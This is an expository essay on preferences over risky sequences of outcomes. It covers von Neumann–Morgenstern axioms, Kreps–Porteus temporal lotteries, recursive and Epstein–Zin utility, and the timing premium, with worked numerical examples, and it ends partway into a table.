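# Preferences over risky sequences of outcomes and the timing of uncertainty

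## What can an agent have preferences over when outcomes unfold over time?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though the theory applies equally to an organisation or a machine. In the textbook case, the agent chooses once, some uncertainty resolves, and one outcome follows. But many choices, such as picking a pension plan or a course of medical treatment, lead to a sequence of outcomes that the agent learns about gradually, often with further choices along the way.

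Economists and operations researchers studied preferences over risky sequences of outcomes in the 1970s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains software agents with numerical rewards, returned to the subject in the late 2010s. Both groups build on an older theory of choice under risk, which does not model when outcomes occur.

### Preferences over lotteries

A preference relation is an ordering of options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that it is indifferent. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. A compound lottery is a lottery whose outcomes can themselves be lotteries.

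An agent's ordering of sure outcomes does not determine how the agent should rank lotteries over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with four outcomes numbered 2, 4, 0 and 5, where the numbers only mark their order. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first lottery ranks higher. Relabelling the best outcome 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the lotteries. To get numbers that can sensibly be averaged, one has to start from preferences over lotteries.

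In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries allow this. Their theorem assumes four axioms. The fruit examples below follow *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

1. Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Offered an apple or a banana, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good, and never lacks an answer.
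2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent that ranks apples above bananas and bananas above chocolate ranks apples above chocolate.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. For some bias of a coin, the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a toss that pays an apple or chocolate.
4. Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails".

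These axioms are not equally secure. Few people dispute transitivity, because an agent that violates it can lose money for certain. If it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a trader can swap its A for B, then B for C, and then charge it a fee to get A back. Completeness is more doubtful, and the game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because it covers hypothetical choices that nobody will ever face. Continuity seems wrong when one outcome is death, since many people think they wouldn't risk their lives for £10 at any odds. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

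Independence has the best-known counterexamples. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it without seeming irrational. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) argues for independence using a coin toss. Suppose someone has tossed the coin but not yet shown the result. If it landed on the side that pays N, the choice between L and M makes no difference. If it landed on the other side, the agent gets whichever of L and M it picked, so it should pick the one it prefers.

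The theorem runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under L and M. The agent ranks lotteries as if it maximised expected utility. It need not calculate anything, or be aware of any such number.

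We can construct u from an agent's preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Suppose the traveller is then offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery, which gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam overall. The utility of the new lottery is therefore 3/8, the average of u(Bangkok) and u(Amsterdam).

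The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and the new function would be u′ = 4u + 1. In general, u is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that au + b represents the same preferences for any b and any positive a, and no other function represents them through its expectation. The absolute level of a utility is therefore arbitrary, but ratios of utility differences are the same on every such scale.

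Multiplying out the probabilities relies on a separate assumption, the reduction of compound lotteries: an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same final odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions it in passing as a technical condition, while Stefánsson lists it as a fifth axiom that is often forgotten. In his example, an agent values £5,000 for three heads in a row exactly as much as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since both chances are 1/8. Some critics object that this leaves no room for liking or disliking the gambling itself. The stages of a compound lottery have no dates in the theorem, so it is a further step to assume that an agent also multiplies the odds when one toss is on Monday and the next is on Tuesday.

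The theorem also puts no restriction on what an outcome is, so an outcome can be a piece of fruit, a holiday or a whole sequence of events.

### States, actions and policies

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the standard model of repeated choice roughly as follows. At each date the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A transition is one such step, from a state through an action to the next state. A trajectory is one realised sequence of states and actions, and a history is the finite part of it up to the present. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does, possibly at random, after each history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state.

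A Markov decision process adds a reward function and a discount factor to this model. The reward function R gives a number for each action in each state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward once for every step that the agent has to wait for it. The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

and the value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy.

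A small decision tree illustrates these terms. On Monday an agent receives 1 and chooses between two contracts. Both pay 5 on Tuesday, and both pay 10 on Wednesday if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Under the Early contract, a clerk tosses the coin on Monday night and immediately tells the agent the result. Under the Late contract, the clerk tosses it on Tuesday night. If the coin lands tails under the Early contract, the agent can also choose on Tuesday to accept the result or dispute it, and disputing it changes Wednesday's payment from 0 to −3.

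If we treat the payments as rewards and set γ = 0.9, the trajectory in which the coin lands heads has a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.6. With tails and no dispute, the return is 1 + 4.5 + 0 = 5.5. Each has probability one half, so the Late contract has a value of 9.55, as does the Early contract for an agent that accepts the result. For an agent that disputes tails, the Early contract has a value of about 8.34.

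An agent that ranks its options by discounted return is thus indifferent to when the clerk tosses the coin. Many reinforcement learning researchers assume the reward hypothesis, which says that a sum of rewards can express any goal. Whether this is true depends on which preferences an agent may have and what those preferences rank.

### Candidate objects of preference

The tree allows four deterministic policies. Each specifies whether the agent takes the Early or the Late contract, and whether it would accept or dispute tails under the Early contract. A policy includes the second choice even if the agent takes the Late contract.

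The simplest thing to rank is a single trajectory, which contains everything that happened, in order. Written as payments only, the tree contains three trajectories: (1, 5, 10), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 5, −3). A trajectory leaves out the odds and what the agent would have done on the branch that chance did not take. Suppose the agent took the Early contract and the coin landed heads. Its trajectory is (1, 5, 10) whether it would have accepted or disputed tails, although only one of those plans risked −3. Pitis therefore objects that it is unclear how to compare bare trajectories at all, since one could judge them by what happened or by how well the agent acted given what could have happened.

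Preferences over lotteries of trajectories take into account how likely each trajectory is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories, and Bowling and colleagues do much the same with finite histories of observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of such lotteries, without reference to the environment. The environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories of each length, and the agent prefers one policy to another when it prefers the resulting lottery at every length beyond some point.

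In the tree, the four policies produce only two lotteries over payments. The policy "early with a dispute" gives even odds of (1, 5, 10) and (1, 5, −3). The other three all give even odds of (1, 5, 10) and (1, 5, 0). These lotteries omit the date of the toss and the agent's plan for any branch it never reaches.

How much drops out depends on how finely the modeller describes a trajectory. A full description of states and actions includes the fact that on Tuesday the agent already knows the result under the Early contract, while under the Late contract the coin is still untossed. These are different trajectories, so an agent can prefer one to the other while obeying every axiom above. The problem of timing arises in its pure form only when the description is the same under both contracts, as it is when it lists only payments.

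A temporal lottery records when uncertainty resolves by pairing today's outcome with a lottery over the temporal lotteries that may begin tomorrow. The idea comes from the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus, whose *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978) gave axioms for agents that distinguish lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. No single cardinal utility function over payment sequences can represent such behaviour. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) uses the payments of the tree, without the dispute, as an example. The Early contract pays 1 today, then offers even odds of (5, 10) and (5, 0). The Late contract pays 1 today, then 5 for sure, and only then offers even odds of 10 and 0. The two contracts give the same odds over payment sequences, but they are different temporal lotteries.

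A preference for early or late news is different from the practical value of early news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, separate the two by distinguishing uncertainty about income from uncertainty about consumption. Someone who learns next year's income early can plan around it, which is useful. If consumption itself is uncertain, there is nothing left to plan, so a preference about timing is purely psychological. In the tree, if the agent consumes each payment on the day it arrives, the only thing it can do with Monday's news is start a dispute, which makes matters worse.

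Temporal lotteries have chance branches but no choice branches, so the Early contract with acceptance is the same temporal lottery whether or not the agent could have disputed the result. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended preferences over temporal lotteries to strategies (policies) in sequential decision problems, so that the theory applies to an agent that still has decisions to make.

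Ranking policies alone is not enough, because a policy specifies what the agent does in every situation, including those that never arise, but not which situation it starts from. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the Late contract to the Early one with acceptance. On Monday, it ranks the policy "Late, but dispute an Early tails" above "Early, and accept tails", because the dispute can never arise under the Late contract. On Tuesday, after an Early tails, it reverses this ranking, since disputing brings −3 and accepting brings 0. No single ranking of policies alone can represent both preferences. Pitis makes the same point with a process whose states fall into two disconnected parts, where one policy is better in the first part and worse in the second.

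Adding a starting state to a policy gives a prospect, which represents the random future that the two produce together. One prospect is to start on Monday with the policy of taking the Late contract and disputing an Early tails. Another is to start on Tuesday, after an Early tails, with the same policy. Pitis likens prospects to the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus because none of the uncertainty in a prospect has resolved yet. He adds an axiom that an agent is indifferent between two policies that generate the same random process from the same state, so plans for unreachable branches do not affect its preferences.

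A prospect leaves out the past, so an agent's preferences over prospects are not well defined if it can reach the same state by two routes and the route affects what it wants next. Pitis rules this out by assuming that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or the history, which he calls Markov preference. Alternatively, the agent can rank historical prospects, each of which pairs a history with the policy the agent follows from the end of that history.

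Rankings of prospects also include comparisons that no agent ever faces. On Monday, the agent chooses among policies that start on Monday, but it never chooses between being in Monday and being in Tuesday after a lost toss. Pitis acknowledges this difficulty and asks the reader to imagine choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, or as a designer who decides which internal state a machine starts in. Aumann doubted completeness because of hypothetical comparisons like these.

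The tree leaves two questions open. When two plans give the same odds over trajectories, does it matter when the uncertainty resolves? And should an agent's preferences be over trajectories, lotteries over them, temporal lotteries, policies or prospects? Answering the second question can also settle the first. An agent that ranks only lotteries over payment sequences cannot prefer the Late contract to the Early one with acceptance, because both give the same lottery.

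## How can two gambles with the same odds differ in when they are settled?

Suppose a business venture will bring either a gain or a loss ten periods from now, and someone considering it knows the odds. Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, point out that she still does not know when she will learn the result. She might learn it after one period or only shortly before the gain or loss occurs. She might also learn gradually, as the odds shift from one period to the next, and the timing of the news might itself be uncertain in advance.

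A lottery over payment sequences doesn't specify when the uncertainty is settled. In their 1978 paper, Kreps and Porteus therefore had the agent rank temporal lotteries, which do. They derived the form of the agent's utility when its preferences over risk at each single date satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Building temporal lotteries backwards

The construction starts at the last date. Take the Early and Late contracts again, and leave out the option to dispute the result for now. A temporal lottery that starts on Wednesday is just a payment, such as 10. A temporal lottery that starts on Tuesday is a pair, made up of Tuesday's payment and a lottery over Wednesday's payments. A temporal lottery that starts on Monday pairs Monday's payment with a lottery over the pairs that could start on Tuesday. If C is the set of possible payments and Δ(X) is the set of lotteries over X,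 then

D(Wednesday) = C,
D(Tuesday) = C × Δ(D(Wednesday)),
D(Monday) = C × Δ(D(Tuesday)).

With more dates, the same step repeats. In this notation, the two contracts are

Early = (1, ½(5, 10) + ½(5, 0)),
Late = (1, (5, ½·10 + ½·0)).

The position of the brackets shows when the coin lands. The Early contract has two possible Tuesdays, while the Late contract has only one. The same notation can describe news that arrives gradually. If the clerk gives a hint on Monday night that moves the chance of heads to either 3/4 or 1/4, the contract becomes (1, ½(5, ¾·10 + ¼·0) + ½(5, ¼·10 + ¾·0)).

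Multiplying out the probabilities turns any temporal lottery into an ordinary lottery over payment sequences, and it turns all three of these contracts into the same one. Zhang (2021) explains in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* that every lottery over sequences comes from at least one temporal lottery and some come from several, so the domain of temporal lotteries is strictly larger. How many temporal lotteries a given lottery comes from depends on what the payments reveal. If Tuesday's payment were 5 after heads and 6 after tails, it would reveal the result, and no temporal lottery with those odds could keep the agent from learning it until Wednesday.

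### The axioms

Kreps and Porteus assume that at each date the agent has a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation over the temporal lotteries that start then. Their results depend mainly on two more axioms.

The temporal substitution axiom is independence applied to one date at a time. Let L, M and N be lotteries that resolve on Monday night, and suppose the agent finds L at least as good as M. Then it must also find αL + (1 − α)N at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N, provided the mixing also happens on Monday night. The same applies to Tuesday-night lotteries mixed on Tuesday night.

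The axiom does not relate a mixture made on Monday night to one made on Tuesday night. The timeless theory has only one way to mix 10 and 0 in equal parts, but here there are two, which produce the Early and the Late contract. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren note in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility* that this makes temporal substitution weaker than ordinary independence for an agent that cares about timing.

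The temporal consistency axiom links preferences held on different dates. Suppose that on Tuesday, after receiving 5, the agent prefers one lottery over Wednesday's payments to another. Then on Monday, if it is certain to receive 5 on Tuesday, it must also prefer to be certain of facing the first lottery afterward. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) classifies this as a case of the usual notion of time consistency, stated with strict preferences. The axiom is a form of dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan preferred beforehand still be preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

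The economists Soo Hong Chew and Larry Epstein later used a closely related axiom called recursivity, which *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) expresses in terms of states. Suppose two temporal lotteries depend on the same coin toss. If the agent would find the first at least as good as the second after seeing heads, and also after seeing tails, then it must find the first at least as good before the toss.

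One can also derive the Kreps–Porteus form without a separate consistency axiom. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren report that completeness, transitivity, continuity and temporal substitution are enough if past payments do not affect preferences. In their version of the theory, they start from a single ranking made at the first date and define the agent's later preferences as whatever that ranking implies about later positions, so the two cannot conflict. But a theory built this way describes what the agent wants on Monday for Tuesday, and it takes a further assumption to conclude that the agent will choose that way on Tuesday.

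### From the axioms to a recursion

We can now derive the agent's utility, again working backwards. To keep the notation light, assume that past payments do not affect its preferences.

The agent's preferences over lotteries that resolve on Tuesday night satisfy independence. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the agent therefore ranks these lotteries by the expected value of a function v that assigns a number to each Wednesday payment.

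The outcomes of a lottery that resolves on Monday night are Tuesday positions (c, m), where c is Tuesday's payment and m is a lottery over Wednesday's payments. Preferences over these lotteries also satisfy independence, so the theorem applies again and gives each position a utility U(c, m).

Now hold Tuesday's payment fixed at 5. We have two ways to rank the lotteries m, by the expected value of v and by U(5, m). Temporal consistency requires both to put them in the same order. When two functions order the same things in the same way, each is an increasing function of the other. So there is some function W, increasing in its second argument, such that

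U(c, m) = W(c, E[v]),

where the expectation is over m. With more dates, the same argument gives

Uₜ(c, m) = Wₜ(c, E[Uₜ₊₁]).

The value of a position today depends on today's payment and the expected value from the next date on. Economists call W, the function that combines the two, an aggregator.

Nothing so far makes W linear in the expected value. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to positive affine transformation only among functions that represent preferences over the same lotteries, but v gets its scale from gambles that resolve on Tuesday night and U from gambles that resolve on Monday night. The axioms require v and U to rank positions the same way, but allow them to differ on how much better one position is than another.

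Conversely, any continuous aggregators that increase in their second argument generate preferences that satisfy the axioms. In the most general version, as Klibanoff and Ozdenoren mention, the utilities and aggregators can also depend on the payments the agent has already received. At each date, the utility scale is unique up to positive affine transformation. Changing the units can therefore stretch or shift the graph of W, but it can't turn a convex function into a concave one, so whether W is convex or concave reflects the agent's preferences rather than the choice of units.

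### Curvature and timing

On Monday the agent compares two numbers:

Early: ½W(5, v(10)) + ½W(5, v(0)),
Late: W(5, ½v(10) + ½v(0)).

If the coin lands on Monday night, the agent applies W to each result and then averages, whereas if it lands on Tuesday night, the agent averages first and then applies W. Monday's payment is the same in both cases, so the agent prefers the contract for which this calculation gives the larger number.

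A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The Early value is the midpoint of such a line, and the Late value is the point on the graph directly above or below it. So the Early value is at least as large as the Late value if W is convex, and no larger if W is concave. If W is linear, the two are equal and the agent has timing neutrality, meaning it is indifferent between early and late resolution when the odds over trajectories are the same.

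Let v(10) = 1 and v(0) = 0. Tuesday's payment is always 5, so we omit it from the notation. The table includes the contract with the Monday-night hint.

| W(v) | Toss on Monday night | Hint on Monday night | Toss on Tuesday night | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v² | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | Early |
| √v | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Late |
| v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

The Early contract is worth 0.5 in every row because the agent averages W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1, which are the same for all three functions. The Late contract is worth (½)² = 0.25 in the first row and √½, or about 0.71, in the second. The hint is worth ½W(¾) + ½W(¼), which lies between the Early and Late values whenever W is curved. Stanca calls such partial news a garbled version of the full result, and interprets a preference for early resolution as a liking for information that the agent cannot use.

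These differences are large. If the coin under the Early contract is biased, with chance p of heads, the contract is worth p under all three functions. An agent with W(v) = v² therefore values a fair toss on Tuesday night the same as a Monday-night toss with a 25% chance of heads. For an agent with W(v) = √v, the equivalent Monday-night toss has a 71% chance of heads.

In general, the agent weakly prefers early resolution at every date if and only if every aggregator is convex in its second argument, and late resolution if and only if every aggregator is concave in that argument. The "only if" part holds because, if an aggregator W violated the relevant condition anywhere, we could pick two continuation values in that region and build a gamble on which the agent's preference would reverse. Some agents fit neither case. For example, an agent whose aggregator is convex for low continuation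 values and concave for high ones would want bad prospects settled early and good ones settled late.

A linear aggregator has the form W(c, v) = a(c) + b(c)v, with b(c) positive. If b is constant, this is ordinary discounted expected utility, as in the discounted return of a Markov decision process. If b varies with c, the discount factor depends on what the agent consumes now, and the MIT lecture slides *Risk and Time* call these Uzawa preferences. Both cases are timing neutral. Deriving rewards from preferences over states and policies leads to the same affine recursion.

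Convexity can also be interpreted as the effect of a hidden choice. The maximum of 2θv − θ² over θ is v², reached at θ = v. So the first agent in the table behaves as if it privately picked a number θ on Tuesday and did better when it already knew the result. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, generalise this idea and suggest that the hidden action could be something like mental preparation.

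### Complications in applying the test

The curvature test assumes that the agent assigns the same odds to both gambles. This is easy to check with a fair coin, but Klibanoff and Ozdenoren give an example in which the agent has to form its own beliefs. A bet pays 9 in one state of the world and 0 in the other. The agent's utility is the square root of the payment, and its convex aggregator squares the expected utility. But the agent thinks the good state has a 50% chance if it will learn the state early and an 80% chance if it will learn it late. The early bet is worth 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 and the late one (0.8 × 3)² = 5.76, so the agent chooses the late bet. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the aggregator was concave. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren need an extra axiom to rule out beliefs that shift in this way.

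It also matters which function we test. Many applied models write the recursion using a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the agent finds as good as a given lottery. In Stanca's notation,

Vₜ(c, m) = u(c) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]).

Here u(c) is the utility of the present payment, β is a discount factor, and φ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]) is the certainty equivalent of utility from the next date on. Utility computed this way is called recursive utility, and economists most often use the Epstein–Zin version.

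One might expect a concave φ to mean a preference for late resolution, but that is a mistake. The agent averages φ(V) rather than V, so on the scale where it takes expectations, the aggregator is

W(c, x) = φ(u(c) + βφ⁻¹(x)).

Take φ(y) = −e^(−y), which is concave. If β = 1, the aggregator simplifies to e^(−u(c))x, which is linear, and the agent is timing neutral. If β is below 1, the aggregator becomes −e^(−u(c))(−x)^β, which is convex, so the same φ now goes with a preference for early resolution. Stanca gives the general condition, which holds exactly when W is convex in x:

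−βφ″(βy + z)/φ′(βy + z) ≤ −φ″(y)/φ′(y) for all y and z.

Pope and Selten have a more basic objection to the Kreps–Porteus theory. They argue that as the chance of one outcome approaches certainty, it should matter less and less when the agent learns the result, because there is almost nothing left to learn. They claim that the theory can't satisfy this condition unless timing never matters. Their proof assumes that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which can differ depending on when the gamble is resolved.

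The recursion above does not have that property. With W(v) = v² and a chance p of heads, the Early contract is worth p and the Late contract p². The gap between them, p(1 − p), shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, and is below 0.01 at p = 0.99. So the objection applies to a theory that attaches a resolution date to each outcome and then averages, but not to the one Kreps and Porteus proposed.

### What happens if the agent reduces compound lotteries

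Suppose we add the reduction of compound lotteries to the axioms and apply it across dates. The agent now multiplies out the odds regardless of when each toss takes place. Both contracts become an even chance of (1, 5, 10) and (1, 5, 0), so it must be indifferent between them:

½W(5, v(10)) + ½W(5, v(0)) = W(5, ½v(10) + ½v(0)).

The same must hold for every pair of payments and all odds, which is possible only if W is linear. If W(v) = v², for example, the equation would require 0.5 to equal 0.25. The derivation therefore fails where temporal consistency allowed W to be any increasing function.

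*Risk and Time* points out that Kreps and Porteus's agents still reduce compound lotteries whose stages resolve at the same date, but need not reduce those whose stages resolve one period apart. For example, if the clerk tosses two coins on Monday night, the agent multiplies the odds as usual.

The slides also raise the question of whether this makes sense for short periods, and how long a period is supposed to be. The worry is fair. If we redraw the model so that 8 p.m. and midnight on Monday are separate dates, the agent may start to care about the gap between two tosses that it previously treated as one lottery, even though neither the agent nor the coins have changed. A modeller who thinks that timing matters over months but not over minutes would have to make W closer to linear as the periods get shorter, and the axioms don't specify how.

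No utility function on payment sequences can represent these preferences, because for any such function F, both contracts have the same expected value, ½F(1, 5, 10) + ½F(1, 5, 0).

Zhang studies models that keep W curved without enlarging the domain. In one, which he calls backward induction bracketing, the agent ranks ordinary lotteries over sequences. For each possible Tuesday payment, it works out the odds for Wednesday given that payment, replaces them with a certainty equivalent, and then averages the results. These lotteries don't record when news arrives, so the agent is timing neutral even though it evaluates risks backwards, one date at a time.

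A drawback of these preferences is that they violate ordinary independence and continuity. In the contracts above, with W(v) = v², Tuesday's payment is 5 either way and reveals nothing, so the agent values the gamble at 0.25. If the payment were one cent higher after heads, it would reveal the result. The agent would then average over two sure outcomes, and the value would jump to about 0.5. Zhang shows that the model satisfies independence and continuity only when it reduces to expected utility. He presents it as a description of how people simplify complicated risks. A jump like this may be tolerable in such a description, but it is harder to accept in a theory of how an agent ought to choose.

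### Choosing strategies

Kreps and Porteus's 1979 paper on dynamic programming extended the theory to strategies, or policies, in problems with a finite number of dates. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every point, leaving only chance, so each strategy produces a temporal lottery. The agent can then rank strategies by their temporal lotteries.

Comparing all strategies one by one quickly becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of decision points. The main result of the 1979 paper is that the agent doesn't have to. It can compute a value for each state by working backwards, using the same aggregators that represent its preferences. If c(s, a) is the payment from taking action a in state s, then the best achievable value is

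Jₜ(s) = maxₐ Wₜ(c(s, a), E[Jₜ₊₁(s′)]),

where s′ is the next state and the expectation uses the probabilities that follow from s and a. An equation of this kind, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, is known as a Bellman equation.

We can apply this to the full decision tree, including the option to dispute tails under the Early contract. We start with Tuesday's choice after tails under the Early contract. Accepting the result leads to a payment of 0 on Wednesday and disputing it leads to −3, so the agent accepts, whatever its aggregator is. We then go back to Monday's choice between the contracts. With W(v) = v², the Early contract is worth 0.5 and the Late contract 0.25, so the best strategy is to take the Early contract and accept tails. With W(v) = √v, the agent takes the Late contract instead. It never has to evaluate taking the Early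 contract and then disputing the result.

The method works because W increases in its second argument. If the agent finds a better way to continue from some state, the value of every earlier state that could lead there rises or stays the same. This argument does not require linearity, so an agent can care a great deal about when uncertainty resolves and still plan by ordinary backward computation, without ever wanting to depart from its plan.

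The result also let Kreps and Porteus apply existing theorems about when an optimal strategy exists and when it can be memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. If past consumption changes what the agent wants, a memoryless strategy may not be optimal. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, handles this case by adding a record of the past to the state. He groups histories that end in the same physical state if the agent ranks all future plans the same way after each of them and they remain equivalent whatever happens next. Under some technical conditions, the Bellman equation then holds on these groups, and no coarser grouping would work.

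If there is no last date, the agent has no point from which to compute values backwards. The value function must then solve an equation in which it appears on both sides, and it isn't obvious that a solution exists or is unique. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) treats a common family of recursive utilities. Existence again follows because better continuations never lower the value of a state, but proving uniqueness takes a further condition on how that value responds when continuation values are scaled up or down.

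## How is caring about timing tied to risk aversion and patience?

Discounted expected utility uses a single curve to describe an agent's attitudes to risk and to variation over time. Suppose the agent gets utility c^ρ/ρ from consuming an amount c, where ρ is below 1 and not zero. The lower ρ is, the more sharply the curve bends. A sharp bend makes the agent dislike both an even chance of consuming 16 or 1 and a known plan to consume 16 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday.

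Economists measure the dislike of risk by the coefficient of relative risk aversion (RRA), which here equals 1 − ρ. They measure the willingness to shift consumption between dates by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which here equals 1/(1 − ρ). The EIS is roughly the percentage by which the agent raises the ratio of later to earlier consumption when the relative price of later consumption falls by 1%. RRA therefore always equals 1/EIS here, so an agent with an RRA of 2 must have an EIS of 0.5. Patience in the usual sense depends separately on the discount factor β.

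There is no obvious reason why risk aversion and patience should go together. Someone may refuse most gambles but happily live cheaply for a year in return for a much richer year afterward.

### Epstein–Zin utility

In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a form of recursive utility with a separate parameter for each attitude, and Philippe Weil published a similar one in 1990. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write it as

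Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β(Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α),

with logarithms replacing the powers of ρ when ρ = 0. The agent first reduces its uncertain future utility to a certainty equivalent, (E[U^α])^(1/α). The parameter α controls only this step, and RRA is now 1 − α. The agent then combines the certainty equivalent with present consumption. The parameter ρ controls this second step, and EIS is still 1/(1 − ρ). If α = ρ, the formula reduces to discounted expected utility. Utility is in units of consumption, so a utility of 3 means that the agent finds its situation as good as consuming 3 at every date for certain.

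For example, an agent might have an RRA of 2 (α = −1), an EIS of 2 (ρ = ½) and β = ½. Because α = −1, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of x or y is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/x + 1/y). The agent consumes 4 on both Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday, the last date, it consumes 16 if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if tails.

If the toss is on Monday night, the agent knows on Tuesday which sequence it will get. Its utility is (½√4 + ½√16)² = 9 after heads and (½√4 + ½√1)² = 2.25 after tails. The harmonic mean of these is 3.6. If the toss is on Tuesday night, the agent first replaces the gamble between 16 and 1 with its harmonic mean, about 1.88. Its utility on Tuesday is (½√4 + ½√1.88)², or about 2.84. This is less than 3.6, so the agent prefers the early toss. The table repeats the calculation for other values of EIS, with RRA held at 2.

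| EIS | 1/EIS | Toss on Monday night | Toss on Tuesday night | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.60 | 2.84 | Early |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.56 | 2.56 | Neither |
| 0.33 | 3 | 2.20 | 2.41 | Late |

An early toss replaces risk with known unevenness in consumption. After an early tails, the agent knows on Tuesday that it will consume 4 that day and 1 the next. If it dislikes risk more than unevenness, it prefers the early toss. In general, an agent with Epstein–Zin utility prefers early resolution if and only if RRA is greater than 1/EIS. The curvature test implies the same condition.

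So choosing the two parameters to fit attitudes to risk and to saving also fixes an attitude to timing. *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2019) quotes the economist Tomasz Strzalecki's remark that, roughly speaking, any two of these three attitudes determine the third.

### The timing premium

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki asked how much such an agent would pay for early news. They define the timing premium as the largest fraction of its consumption, now and at every later date, that the agent would give up to have all risk resolve at the next date. If U₀ is its utility when risk resolves gradually and U₀* its utility when all risk resolves at the next date, the premium is

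π* = 1 − U₀/U₀*.

In the example with an EIS of 2, utility on Monday is about 3.80 with the early toss and 3.40 with the late one, so the agent would give up about 11% of its consumption on all three days to get the early toss. It would do so even though it could not use the early result, because the risk is about consumption itself.

They applied this test to a model of financial markets that the economists Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004. The model is meant to explain, among other things, why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Explanations that rely on extreme risk aversion are unpopular, and since Mehra and Prescott's work in 1985 most economists have treated an RRA of 10 as the upper limit. In Bansal and Yaron's long-run risk model, consumption growth has a small component that fades by only about 2% a month, so a bad shock to it lowers growth for years. The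 model has a representative investor with Epstein–Zin utility, an EIS of 1.5 and an RRA of 7.5 or 10.

When EIS is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has an exact formula:

π* = 1 − exp[(α/2) × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + k²β²/(1 − βa)²)].

Here σ is the monthly volatility of consumption growth, a is the share of the persistent component that remains after a month, and k is the size of shocks to that component relative to σ. With Bansal and Yaron's values (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, a = 0.979 and k = 0.044) and an RRA of 10, the premium is 27%. Setting k to zero removes the persistent component and lowers the premium to about 7%, so most of the premium comes from small, long-lasting shocks.

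Epstein and colleagues computed the other cases numerically, including two models in which rare disasters sharply reduce consumption.

| Consumption growth | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
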